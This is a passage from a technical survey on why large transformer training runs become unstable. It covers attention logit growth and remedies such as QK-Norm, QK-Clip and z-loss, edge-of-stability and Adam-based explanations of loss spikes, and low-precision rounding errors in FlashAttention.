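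where $d_h$ is the length of a query or key. Both weight matrices appear in the product, so doubling both quadruples every logit. In Giorlandino and Goldt's theory, the default starting scores are about a seventieth of the threshold for entropy collapse. To reach the threshold, each matrix needs to grow only by a factor of $\sqrt{70}$, about 8.4.

Suppose a token's logits for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, and training then doubles both matrices twice:

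| Logits | Attention weights | $p_1(1-p_1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 8, 4, 0 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.0003 | 0.018 |
| 32, 16, 0 | 0.9999999, 0.0000001, ~0 | 0.0000001 |

The last column is the derivative of the leading weight with respect to its own logit. It falls almost to zero, so if attention has settled on the wrong token, the gradient can barely correct it. When two tokens nearly tie for first place, the derivative stays near 0.25, but a small change in the block's input now moves the logits 16 times as far, and attention can jump from one token to the other. A network with very large logits can therefore have vanishing gradients for most tokens and huge ones for a few.

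Wortsman and colleagues traced the growth in attention scores to longer query and key vectors, not to better alignment between them. The scores also grew when they replaced the softmax with a function that acts on each score separately, so the softmax does not cause the growth, although the growth affects it.

Adam probably contributes to this growth, especially in wide networks. If the gradients are steady, every entry of an update is about $\pm\eta$. A $w \times w$ update then has Frobenius norm $\eta w$, and its largest singular value is at least $\eta\sqrt{w}$. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (Zhai, Likhomanenko et al., 2023) derives a version of this bound that allows for gradient noise, which lowers the bound. At the same learning rate, the largest singular value can therefore grow faster in wider matrices.

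### Entropy collapse in vision models

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at Google scaled them up from the previous largest dense model, which had 4 billion parameters. The team's models with about 8 billion parameters diverged after a few thousand training steps. Their attention logits had become extremely large, and nearly all the attention went to single tokens. Normalizing the queries and keys prevented the divergence, and the 22-billion-parameter model completed 177,000 steps.

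Smaller models can fail in the same way. *QUEST* (2026) reports that the largest logits of ViT-Base, a common small vision transformer, rose rapidly before training crashed around 20,000 iterations.

Zhai and colleagues measured the concentration of attention by its entropy,

$$H_i = -\sum_j A_{ij} \ln A_{ij}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight token $i$ gives to token $j$. It is $\ln T$ when attention is uniform over $T$ tokens and zero when one token takes everything. In their vision transformer, dips in entropy coincided with oscillations in the loss. When they doubled the learning rate, the entropy fell to near zero in every layer and training diverged.

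This coincidence cannot show which came first, so they intervened by multiplying all attention logits by ten in the middle of training. Doing this at epoch 10, during warm-up, drove the entropy to near zero, pushed the sharpness (the largest curvature of the loss) past the optimizer's stability limit, and made training unstable. At epoch 50, the entropy fell less and the model recovered, though with lower final accuracy. Concentrated attention can therefore cause instability, but a sudden tenfold jump is harsher than the gradual growth in a normal run.

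They also proved a lower limit on the entropy. Let $\sigma$ be the largest singular value of $W_K W_Q^\top$ times that of $XX^\top$, where the rows of $X$ are the token vectors. Then

$$H_i \ge \ln\left(1 + (T-1)b\right) + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{T(T-1)}\,b}{1 + (T-1)b}, \qquad b = e^{-\sigma\sqrt{T/(T-1)}}$$

For 1,024 tokens, uniform attention has an entropy of 6.9. The lower limit on entropy is 6.4 at $\sigma = 5$, 0.49 at $\sigma = 10$ and 0.00004 at $\sigma = 20$. This steep fall explains how collapse can be abrupt, but the formula is not useful for forecasting it. Normalized vectors with 2,048 entries make the second factor of $\sigma$ at least 2,048. Even after the usual division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, $\sigma$ is above 100 in an ordinary untrained network, so the limit is practically zero although attention is healthy.

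As a remedy, Zhai and colleagues proposed σReparam, which divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value and multiplies it by one learned number $\gamma$. A standard vision transformer diverged in seven of eight settings without σReparam but converged in all eight with it, even though the Pre-LN normalizations had also been removed. $\gamma$ can grow without limit, but its updates do not get larger as the matrix gets wider.

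### Normalizing queries and keys

Query-key normalization (QK-Norm), the remedy used in the 22-billion-parameter model, normalizes the query and key vectors directly. After RMSNorm, each query or key has length $\sqrt{d_h}$, so no logit can exceed $\sqrt{d_h}$, which is 11.3 for the common length of 128. This limit stays the same however large the weight matrices grow. The learned factors in the normalization can still raise it, but there are only a few hundred of them, and all tokens share them.

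QK-Norm discards the information carried by the lengths of queries and keys. A query's length sets how sharply its token concentrates attention, and a key's length sets how strongly its token attracts it. In *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use this information by exchanging key lengths between texts while keeping the directions. The loss rose by 0.188 in a model with 190 million parameters and ordinary attention, but by only 0.00012 with QK-Norm.

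An ordinary model clearly relies on the lengths, but a model trained without them seems to manage almost as well. Tao and colleagues compared both with their own method, QK-MAP, on held-out text:

| Parameters | Ordinary attention | QK-Norm | QK-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 4.19 | 4.10 | 3.98 |
| 370 million | 3.54 | 3.52 | 3.45 |
| 760 million | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.13 |
| 1 billion | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.07 |
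| 7 billion | 2.89 | 2.90 | 2.86 |

QK-Norm never raises the loss by more than 0.01. QK-MAP, which has the lowest loss at every size, passes the block's input through sines and cosines before forming queries and keys. Rescaling the input then changes the pattern of the features but not their overall size. However, the query and key matrices come after this step and can still grow, so the logits remain quadratic in the weights. Ordinary attention also trained successfully at all five sizes, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether QK-MAP would stabilize an unstable run.

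*QUEST* normalizes only the keys. Each query's norm still controls how sharp its attention is, and the logits grow in proportion to one matrix instead of two. In its vision experiments, this kept the largest logits stable.

### Capping the logits

Soft-capping replaces each logit $z$ with $c\tanh(z/c)$, which cannot exceed $c$. With $c = 50$, a logit of 10 becomes 9.9, so small logits barely change. Logits of 200 and 300 become 49.97 and 50.00, so the cap removes almost all of the difference between them. The derivative at 200 is about 0.001.

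The queries and keys can also keep growing even when the scores are capped. Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025) rejected soft-capping for this reason in *Kimi K2*. Their model, from Moonshot AI and unrelated to K2-Horizon, is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. They could not use QK-Norm either, because at inference Kimi K2 never builds the full keys that QK-Norm would have to normalize. It stores a short compressed vector for each token instead, to save memory.

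### QK-Clip and the Muon optimizer

The problem was pressing because Moonshot trained with Muon. Models learn more from each token with Muon than with AdamW, but Moonshot found that their logits exploded more often. Muon takes the running average of the gradients for a weight matrix, $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, and replaces it with approximately $UV^\top$. All singular values of the update are then nearly equal, whereas a typical Adam update has a few large ones. *Kimi K2* hypothesizes that an update that pushes in every direction is more likely to line up with directions in which the weights are already large and enlarge them further. Multiplying the query and key matrices compounds any such growth. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, the largest logit soon passed 1,000 under plain Muon.

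QK-Clip shrinks the weights themselves. Attention blocks run several copies of attention in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries and keys, and QK-Clip treats each head separately:

1. Run the forward and backward passes and take the usual Muon step.
2. For each head, look up $S$, the largest attention logit in the batch just processed.
3. If $S$ is at most 100, leave the head alone.
4. Otherwise compute $\gamma = 100/S$ and multiply the head's query and key matrices by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ each.

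If $S$ is 400, then $\gamma$ is 0.25, so QK-Clip halves both the query and key weight matrices, and every logit falls to a quarter of its size. In Kimi K2, all heads share the part of each key that encodes the token's position. For that part, QK-Clip multiplies the query weights by the full $\gamma$ and leaves the shared key weights unchanged, so that clipping one head does not affect the others.

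QK-Clip acts after the optimizer step, so a batch that produces excessive logits still contributes its full gradient. The clip prevents sustained logit growth but cannot undo a bad step. *Musec* (2026) reports that small models trained with Muon and QK-Clip still failed or oscillated at very high learning rates.

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The published loss curve is unsmoothed and leaves out only the very beginning. In the first 70,000 steps, attention logits exceeded QK-Clip's threshold of 100 at least once in 12.7% of the heads. After that, the largest logits fell below 100 in every head, and QK-Clip was inactive for roughly the last 70% of the run. In a small model with 3 billion parameters, even a threshold of 30 had a negligible effect on the loss.

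This is a remarkable record for a run of that size, but Moonshot did not train a second Kimi K2 without QK-Clip for comparison. Based on the 53-billion-parameter test, the logits would probably have exploded without it, but the test doesn't show how many spikes would have followed or how much the rest of the design contributed to the smooth curve.

A model with logits above the threshold of 100 is also not necessarily failing. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured logits near 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B, a model that works well. They came from heads that send most of their attention to one uninformative token, usually the first, which lets a head contribute little when its output would not be useful. A threshold of 100 would have clipped about 27 such heads. By contrast, when Wortsman and colleagues forced large logits onto a 10-million-parameter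 model, its loss got worse at around 1,000. The effect of large logits evidently depends as much on which heads have them as on how large they are.

### What the models of 2026 use

Both approaches are still in use. Tao and colleagues name OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 among the models with QK-Norm. DeepSeek trained its V4 models mostly with Muon but redesigned attention so that a single compressed vector serves as both key and value. RMSNorm can normalize that vector directly, so DeepSeek dropped QK-Clip. Those runs still had loss spikes, which accompanied outliers in the expert layers, so controlling attention logits removes only one source of instability.

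Motif Technologies kept QK-Clip for Motif 3. It reads the largest logit from the running maximum that fast attention software already computes, which adds negligible overhead. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, consider this measurement impractical in large runs because the software never stores the full table of logits, so engineers must modify it or repeat the calculation. Motif 3 suggests that the obstacle is a one-time programming effort rather than ongoing extra computation. In *Musec*'s small models, Muon with QK-Clip was the slowest method, but by no more than about 6%.

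### Output logits that wander

The output logits can grow for a different reason. Adding the same number $c$ to all of them multiplies every $e^{z_i}$ by $e^c$, and the softmax divides this factor out. The loss therefore doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits, so it doesn't correct any drift in that level.

Plain gradient descent would not push them away in the first place. If the correct token is $t$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i - 1$ for $i = t$ and $p_i$ for every other token. The output matrix has one row per token in the vocabulary, and because these derivatives sum to zero, the updates do not change the average of its rows.

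Adam breaks this balance because it rescales every weight separately. Suppose three tokens have steady gradients of −0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which sum to zero. Adam turns them into steps of about $+\eta$, $-\eta$ and $-\eta$, so the average moves by $-\eta/3$. In a real vocabulary, most tokens are rarely the correct one, so their gradients are tiny but consistently push their logits down. Adam turns these tiny gradients into full-sized steps. This probably explains why Wortsman and colleagues saw the output logits become very negative towards the end of training.

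In exact arithmetic, the drift would be harmless, which is why Chen and colleagues blame rounding error for the failures.

### The z-loss and when weight decay is enough

The usual remedy, which Google introduced with its language model PaLM in 2022, gives the loss a preferred level. With $Z = \sum_j e^{z_j}$, the ordinary loss for a correct token $t$ is

$$-\ln p_t = \ln Z - z_t$$

Shifting all logits by $c$ raises both terms by $c$, so their difference stays the same. But $\ln Z$ alone does change, which makes it a measure of the level. The z-loss penalizes its square:

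$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p_t + \lambda (\ln Z)^2, \qquad \lambda = 10^{-4}$$

The penalty is smallest at $Z = 1$, where the logits equal the log probabilities. It adds $2\lambda p_i \ln Z$ to the derivative of the loss with respect to token $i$'s logit. These terms sum to $2\lambda \ln Z$ over the vocabulary, so gradient descent on the penalty always pushes $\ln Z$ towards 0. The penalty is 0.0025 at $\ln Z = -5$ but 0.81 at $\ln Z = -90$, which is large enough to outweigh the small improvements in loss late in training.

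The z-loss mainly controls the level of the logits that matter for the prediction. Its gradient with respect to each token's logit is proportional to $p_i$, so it hardly affects improbable tokens. For example, if the correct token has a logit of 0 and all the others are at −1,000, $\ln Z$ is practically zero and so is the penalty.

Chen and colleagues compared it with two remedies that act on the drift itself. The first, μ-centering, subtracts the average row from the output matrix after every step. The second preserves the zero sum by training the output matrix with gradient descent and momentum instead of AdamW. All three reduced logit growth and made training more stable in models with 404 million parameters. At the highest learning rate, training remained stable with gradient descent but failed with AdamW, even when AdamW was tuned separately for the output matrix and combined with either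 of the other remedies. Gradient descent also needs less memory than AdamW, but it requires its own learning rate.

Weight decay offers some protection with no added overhead. If Adam moves the average weight by at most $\eta$ per step and decay removes a fraction $\lambda_w$ of it, the average can drift no further than $\eta/\lambda_w$, where the two balance. With Wortsman and colleagues' decay of 0.0001, that limit is 10 at a learning rate of 0.001 but 1,000 at a rate of 0.1. Common software multiplies the decay by the learning rate, so the limit becomes $1/\lambda_w$ at any learning rate, or 10 for a typical setting of 0.1.

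The experiments fit the view that weight decay limits the drift but does not remove it. Wortsman and colleagues found the instability at every model size without weight decay, but when they used it, the larger models they tested were stable even without the z-loss. Chen and colleagues found that weight decay delays the failure, so a short enough run may finish before it happens. For long runs or high learning rates, the z-loss adds protection for little extra compute. The open project Marin still includes it in its latest training recipe, where removing it made results substantially worse.

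## Curvature, step size and the Adam optimizer as sources of loss spikes

A loss spike can develop within a few dozen steps, whereas growing logits can take thousands to ruin a training run. The simplest cause of a spike is an optimizer step that is too large for the curvature of the loss.

### The limit on the step size

Take a loss with one parameter and constant curvature, $L(q) = \lambda q^2/2$. Its gradient is $\lambda q$, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

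$$q_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,q_t$$

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if $1-\eta\lambda$ lies between −1 and 1, which means $\eta < 2/\lambda$. If the curvature is 20, the learning rate must be below 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.09, each step multiplies $q$ by −0.8, so it switches sides at every step but gets closer to the minimum. At 0.11 the factor is −1.2, and after 50 steps $q$ is about 9,000 times its starting size.

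With many parameters, the curvature of the loss depends on direction. The sharpness is the largest curvature, which is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ diverges once the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, even if the loss is flat in every other direction.

The loss of a neural network is not quadratic, so its curvature changes as the weights move. Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues showed in 2020 how much this matters, and Farid illustrates their point with a loss that has only two parameters:

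$$L(w_1, w_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$$

The minima form a valley along the curve $w_1w_2 = 1$, and the curvature across the valley is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. At (1, 1) the curvature is 2, so any learning rate below 1 is stable. At (4, 0.25) it is 16.06, and the learning rate limit is about 0.12.

Suppose training starts just beside the valley, at (4, 0.26), with a learning rate of 0.15. The loss climbs from 0.0008 to about 2.5 in 13 steps, an increase of about 3,000 times, and by step 21 it is lower than at the start. The weights settle near (3.1, 0.32), where the curvature is 9.7 and the learning-rate limit is 0.21. Lewkowycz and colleagues called this a catapult because the spike throws the weights into a flatter part of the valley.

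To see why the curvature falls, let $r = w_1w_2 - 1$ and $S = w_1^2 + w_2^2$. One step changes $S$ by

$$-4\eta\, r(1+r) + \eta^2 r^2 S$$

Since $r$ changes sign at every step, the term linear in $r$ roughly cancels, and the curvature changes on average by $\eta r^2(\eta S - 4)$. The oscillation therefore lowers the curvature if the learning rate is below $4/S$, here about 0.25, so a learning rate slightly above the first limit causes only a temporary loss spike. Above $4/S$, which is twice the first limit, the oscillation raises the curvature and the loss diverges.

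### Why training drifts to the limit

The limit is harder to respect because sharpness usually rises during training. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Jeremy Cohen and colleagues report that as long as gradient descent is stable, it has an overwhelming tendency to increase the sharpness, which they call progressive sharpening. The effect was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and they did not know its cause.

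Once the sharpness reaches $2/\eta$, it stops rising and stays close to that value. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the loss keeps falling over long periods, though not at every step. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) gives the example of a small image classifier trained at a learning rate of 0.02. Its sharpness rose for about 2,200 steps until it reached $2/0.02 = 100$, then stayed near 100.

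A quadratic loss would have diverged at that point. Damian and colleagues explain the difference by the next term in the Taylor expansion, the cubic one. If the weights swing by $\pm x$ along the sharpest direction, the loss averaged over a swing is about $L + Sx^2/2$, where $S$ is now the sharpness. Gradient descent lowers this average, so a wide swing pushes the weights towards smaller $S$. With $y$ for the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, the equations are

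$$x_{t+1} \approx -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} \approx y_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta x_t^2\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of progressive sharpening and $\beta$ is the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness. The cycle has four stages:

1. While $x$ is small, the sharpness rises steadily.
2. When $y$ becomes positive, the swings grow exponentially.
3. Once $x$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$, the sharpness starts to fall.
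4. When $y$ becomes negative, the swings die out and the cycle begins again.

These predator-prey equations assume a single unstable direction, which may be too simple for transformers. Farid trained a one-block transformer on full batches and found two to six Hessian eigenvalues above the limit of $2/\eta$ at once, with the sharpness 5% to 14% over it. The average curvature along the actual steps was still within 0.2% of $2/\eta$. Sharpness above the limit therefore doesn't by itself show that a run is failing.

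### The limit for Adam

Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of its average squared gradient $v$, so directions with small $v$ behave as if they were more sharply curved. Stability therefore depends on the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of $P^{-1}H$, where $H$ is the Hessian and $P$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $\sqrt{v}+\epsilon$.

Momentum changes the limit too. If an unstable weight flips from side to side, its gradient changes sign at every step, and Adam's average $m$ cancels most of it. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, only $0.1/1.9 = 1/19$ of an alternating gradient survives. The limit is therefore 19 times higher than for plain gradient descent:

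$$\frac{2 + 2\beta_1}{(1-\beta_1)\,\eta} = \frac{38}{\eta}$$

This calculation holds $P$ fixed, but Adam updates $P$ at every step. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the calculation still works under Adam. In several image networks and at many settings, the preconditioned sharpness settled near $38/\eta$ when training used full batches, and stayed lower when it used small ones.

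Adam has a second way to escape instability, because growing swings produce large gradients, which raise $v$ and shorten the steps. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, Adam restored stability this way at a small learning rate, while the ordinary sharpness kept rising. At a larger learning rate, the weights also moved to a flatter region, as in the catapult. Networks trained with a lower $\beta_2$, which lets $v$ react faster, ended in sharper regions.

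### What warm-up does to curvature

Warm-up gradually raises $\eta$, so the limit $38/\eta$ falls. Cohen and colleagues trained a translation transformer with a learning rate that rose to 0.001 over 40,000 steps, which lowered the limit from 380,000 at step 4,000 to 38,000 at the end of warm-up. With large batches, the preconditioned sharpness rose to the limit and then followed it down.

On this account, warm-up works because the network never exceeds the limit by much. Each small excess pushes the weights towards flatter regions or raises $v$. Starting at the full learning rate could put the network far above the limit at once, which can end in divergence, as in the two-parameter example.

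The Post-LN transformer failed late in warm-up, with jumps in preconditioned sharpness and loss. This fits the curvature explanation but does not show which jump caused the other. It also fits the explanations based on gradient size and on Post-LN's dependence on its blocks, since both properties affect how quickly the loss changes when the weights move.

### When Adam's second average lags

Adam's extra protection depends on $v$ reacting in time. Suppose a weight has had a steady gradient of 1 and the gradient suddenly grows to 10 and stays there. Adam should keep moving the weight by about $\eta$ per step. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the actual steps, in multiples of $\eta$, are:

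| Steps since the jump | $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | $\beta_2 = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.1 |

With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, Adam's running averages of the gradient ($m$) and the squared gradient ($v$) adjust at similar speeds, and the step hardly changes. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $m$ catches up within about 20 steps while $v$ needs more than a thousand, so the weight's updates stay several times too large for a long time.

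After the gradient falls, a large $\beta_2$ can delay Adam's response to instability. If the gradient drops from 1 to 0.01, then after 1,000 steps at $\beta_2 = 0.999$ the value of $\sqrt{v}$ is still 0.61. As it continues to fall, the preconditioned sharpness rises. If the sharpness then crosses the stability limit, the gradient starts to grow, but $v$ cannot rise until the gradient exceeds $\sqrt{v}$, which takes a sixtyfold increase. At $\beta_2 = 0.95$, $\sqrt{v}$ would already have fallen to 0.01 and would respond almost immediately.

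Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, isolated this mechanism on the loss $\theta^2/2$. Its curvature is always 1, so changing curvature cannot explain a spike. With $\beta_2 = 0.99$, the preconditioned sharpness crossed the limit at step 782. For the next 63 steps the gradient grew while $\sqrt{v}$ kept shrinking by about 0.5% per step, and the loss spiked. Setting $\beta_1 = 0.6$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$ produced only small oscillations.

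In a small network fitting a 50-dimensional function, the ordinary sharpness levelled off early while $v$ kept falling. The preconditioned sharpness crossed the limit at step 179, and the loss spiked at step 184. Increasing $\epsilon$ to 0.1 at that moment, which caps how far the steps can lengthen, prevented the spike, and this is stronger evidence of a causal link than the timing alone.

Bai and colleagues attribute the five-step delay to direction. The loss can keep falling while the sharpest direction is unstable, as long as the gradient $g$ points mostly elsewhere. For plain gradient descent, the second-order Taylor expansion predicts a rise in the loss on the next step only if

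$$\frac{g^\top H g}{\|g\|^2} > \frac{2}{\eta}$$

The curvature along the gradient can never exceed the sharpness. A test using the Adam equivalent of this curvature matched all seven spikes in a transformer with about 10 million parameters, once it required the curvature to stay above the limit for three consecutive steps. The last of these is the step after the one being judged, so the test detects a spike that has already begun and gives almost no warning.

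They also trained a 187-million-parameter language model on 100 billion tokens. It had several spikes at $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and fewer at lower values. Lowering $\beta_2$ is sound advice, and most large runs already follow it. The K2-Horizon models, for example, all used 0.95. But large runs at 0.95 still have spikes, so a slowly updating $v$ cannot explain all of them.

### Layers that stop moving, then move together

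*A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier theory based on runs of that kind. The paper covers four language models at Meta, all with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. The models with 7 and 30 billion parameters trained without spikes, the one with 65 billion was moderately unstable, and the one with 546 billion had prominent spikes. The 30- and 65-billion-parameter models had the same width and batch size, but the larger one had 80 layers instead of 36.

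The theory concerns the ratio $m/\sqrt{v}$. If a weight's gradients are unrelated from one step to the next, they mostly cancel in $m$, and with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ the ratio typically has a magnitude of about 0.23. Across a layer, the ratios then form a bell curve around zero. If each weight's gradient repeats from step to step, its ratio is close to +1 or −1, and the distribution has two peaks.

Molybog and colleagues propose the following sequence:

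1. Early layers learn good features, and their gradients shrink until they are far below $\epsilon$.
2. The $\epsilon$ in Adam's denominator then outweighs $\sqrt{v}$, so these layers almost stop moving.
3. Because the weights barely change and large batches contain little noise, each weight now gets nearly the same gradient at every step. The ratio $m/\sqrt{v}$ develops two peaks, but $\epsilon$ hides them.
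4. The later layers keep changing. Eventually a batch arrives for which the early features are wrong, and the early gradients jump above $\epsilon$.
5. The hidden ratios become real updates, and whole layers move at once. The loss rises, the gradients grow further, and the process feeds itself.
6. The large gradients soon vary from step to step. The correlation disappears, and training usually recovers.

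The jump in step 5 can be abrupt. A weight with a steady gradient of $10^{-10}$ moves by $0.01\eta$ per step. If the next gradient is $10^{-7}$, the weight moves by $0.31\eta$, about 30 times as far, even with $\beta_2 = 0.95$.

Several observations are consistent with the theory. Layers with two-peaked ratios appeared in the larger models but not in the two stable ones. In two spikes of the largest model, the gradients of early layers rose one step before the loss. The theory also explains Google's finding with PaLM that skipping some batches can avert a spike, although the same batches do no harm later. According to the theory, a spike requires both an unusual batch and an optimizer in a vulnerable state.

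Molybog and colleagues' mathematical argument is weaker than their observations. Their claim that such synchronized updates hardly point downhill assumes that a random vector in high dimensions is almost orthogonal to the vector of its signs, which is false for independent Gaussian entries, where the cosine between the two is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.8, in any dimension. Their conclusion that the safe learning rate falls in proportion to the number of weights relies on modelling the Hessian as the square of a random matrix, but measured Hessians have a few large eigenvalues and many small ones. The derivation therefore does not establish that synchronized updates are dangerous, though they may well be, because they are several times longer than usual and affect many weights at once.

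### Does language-model pretraining run at the edge?

The early work on the edge of stability mostly used image networks and full batches. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, looked for it in ordinary pretraining with AdamW. They examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 to 787 million parameters. (An earlier abstract of the study gives an upper size of 1.7 billion.)

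With random batches, the sharpness alone no longer determines the limit, because the Hessian differs from batch to batch. Cai and colleagues therefore measured the limit by simulation. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation, froze Adam's $v$, and ran the optimizer on the approximation at a range of learning rates. The critical rate is the lowest one at which the weights diverge. Training is at the edge of stability if the critical rate is close to the learning rate in use.

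Cai and colleagues found that the Hessian always had some negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions in which the loss curves downward. The quadratic approximation also fails in these directions. For a curvature of $-c$, it predicts that each step multiplies the displacement by $1 + \eta c$, which exceeds one at any learning rate. If $\eta c$ is 0.01, the predicted displacement grows 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps. Real training remains stable because the loss does not curve downward forever. After warm-up, the strongest negative curvature was at most a tenth of the strongest positive curvature, a regime they call the edge of convexity. They cancelled the negative curvature before looking for the edge of stability.

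At many checkpoints, the critical rate was then close to the actual one. In a typical case, the approximation was stable at the training rate but exploded at 1.2 times that rate. There were two main exceptions:

- After a large enough cut in the learning rate, training left the edge and did not return.
- With small batches, the critical rate stayed well above the actual rate. The batch size at which the edge appeared tended to be larger on datasets with a larger critical batch size, the size beyond which bigger batches bring little further benefit.

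At very high learning rates, training went past the edge of stability. With a peak learning rate of 0.04, the critical rate was on average only a tenth of the actual rate, yet the runs finished, though with a higher loss. An alarm set at the quadratic limit would therefore go off during much of a healthy run, and even a tenfold violation does not guarantee divergence. Exceeding the limit predicts that small disturbances will start to grow, but whether they become a spike depends on how soon the curvature falls or $v$ rises.

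### Telling the explanations apart

There are therefore three competing explanations for loss spikes in large runs. The loss may become sharper faster than the weights can move away from the sharp region, Adam's second-moment estimate $v$ may adjust too late, or dormant early layers may all become active at once. Farid lists the cause of these spikes as an open problem, and the evidence supports this.

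The lagging-$v$ explanation is the best tested, but mostly in small models and at $\beta_2$ of 0.99 or more. DeepSeek's V4 runs count against it as a general explanation, because they had spikes even though Muon, their main optimizer, keeps no average of squared gradients. Molybog and colleagues have evidence from large models, but they observed the spikes without experimentally removing the proposed cause. They acknowledge that showing Adam is responsible would require a large run with a different optimizer.

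The success of a lower $\beta_2$ does not separate the first two accounts, because a faster $v$ also compensates for a loss that really is becoming sharper. A lower learning rate should help under all three. Measurements in the steps before a spike would be more informative:

| Explanation | Ordinary curvature along the update | $\sqrt{v}$ in the unstable weights | Ratio $m/\sqrt{v}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
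| Sharpening loss | Rises | Keeps pace with the gradient | Bell curve |
| Lagging $v$ | Steady | Falls while the gradient grows | Close to zero |
| Dormant early layers | Steady until the jump | Below $\epsilon$ | Two peaks |

The last two columns can be computed from numbers that Adam already stores. The first requires a Hessian-vector product, which takes as much compute as a few gradient computations. Bai and colleagues found tracking curvature this way demanding in models much larger than 200 million parameters, but an engineer could restart from a checkpoint shortly before a spike and measure curvature only for the few hundred steps that matter.

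The same restart can also be run with $\epsilon$ lowered well before the spike. If dormant layers are the cause, this should keep those layers updating and prevent the spike. If the cause is instead that $v$ is lagging in weights where $\sqrt{v}$ is far above $\epsilon$, the spike should still occur.

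## Low-precision arithmetic and noisy data as causes of divergence

In a large run, the hardware rounds almost every number, and the training text contains some junk. Either can make the run diverge, but the explanations so far assume exact gradients and text that is all ordinary language.

### Number formats and rounding

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a fraction that holds its digits. Formats with fewer bits save time and memory but leave wider gaps between the numbers they can represent:

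| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Next number above 1 | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 1.00000012 | about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 1.0078 | about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |
| FP8 (common version) | 4 | 3 | 1.125 | 448 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 |

The gap between adjacent BF16 numbers doubles at every power of two. It is 0.03125 between 4 and 8, and 8 between 1,024 and 2,048. Suppose the exact result of a sum is −4.70399. The nearest BF16 numbers are −4.6875 and −4.71875. The sum lies just past their midpoint, −4.703125, so the hardware rounds it to −4.71875, an error of about −0.015.

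Most large runs use mixed precision to limit errors from low-precision arithmetic. They multiply numbers in BF16 or a smaller format, but add up the products in FP32 and keep a master copy of the weights in FP32.

Small errors do little harm if they cancel. Suppose each step adds an independent error with mean $b$ and standard deviation $s$. After $n$ steps, the total is roughly

$$nb \pm s\sqrt{n}$$

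If $b$ is only 1% of $s$, the bias contributes a tenth as much as the noise after 100 steps, as much as the noise after 10,000, and ten times as much after a million. A short test can therefore miss a bias that would ruin a much longer run.

Ordinary rounding is nearly unbiased when the discarded digits are effectively random, but not when they follow a pattern. Stochastic rounding removes the bias by choosing randomly between the two nearest representable values, with the closer one more likely. For example, it would round −4.70399 to −4.71875 about 53% of the time and to −4.6875 otherwise. The result is correct on average but noisier than with ordinary rounding.

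### A biased term in FlashAttention

For more than two years, users reported that the loss could suddenly explode when they trained GPT-2 in BF16 with FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention quickly. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, reproduced the failure in a 12-layer model and traced it to one term in the backward pass.

With $A_{ij}$ again standing for the attention weights, let $v_j$ be the value of token $j$, $o_i$ the attention output for token $i$, and $u_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $o_i$. The gradient with respect to the attention logit is

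$$g_{ij} = A_{ij}\left(u_i \cdot v_j - \delta_i\right), \qquad \delta_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(u_i \cdot v_j) = u_i \cdot o_i$$

Subtracting $\delta_i$ makes each row of $g$ sum to zero. FlashAttention calculates it as $u_i \cdot o_i$, using the output it saved in BF16. If rounding makes $\delta_i$ too large by $e_i$, the gradient of the query matrix is off by

$$-\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_i e_i\, x_i^\top \bar{k}_i$$

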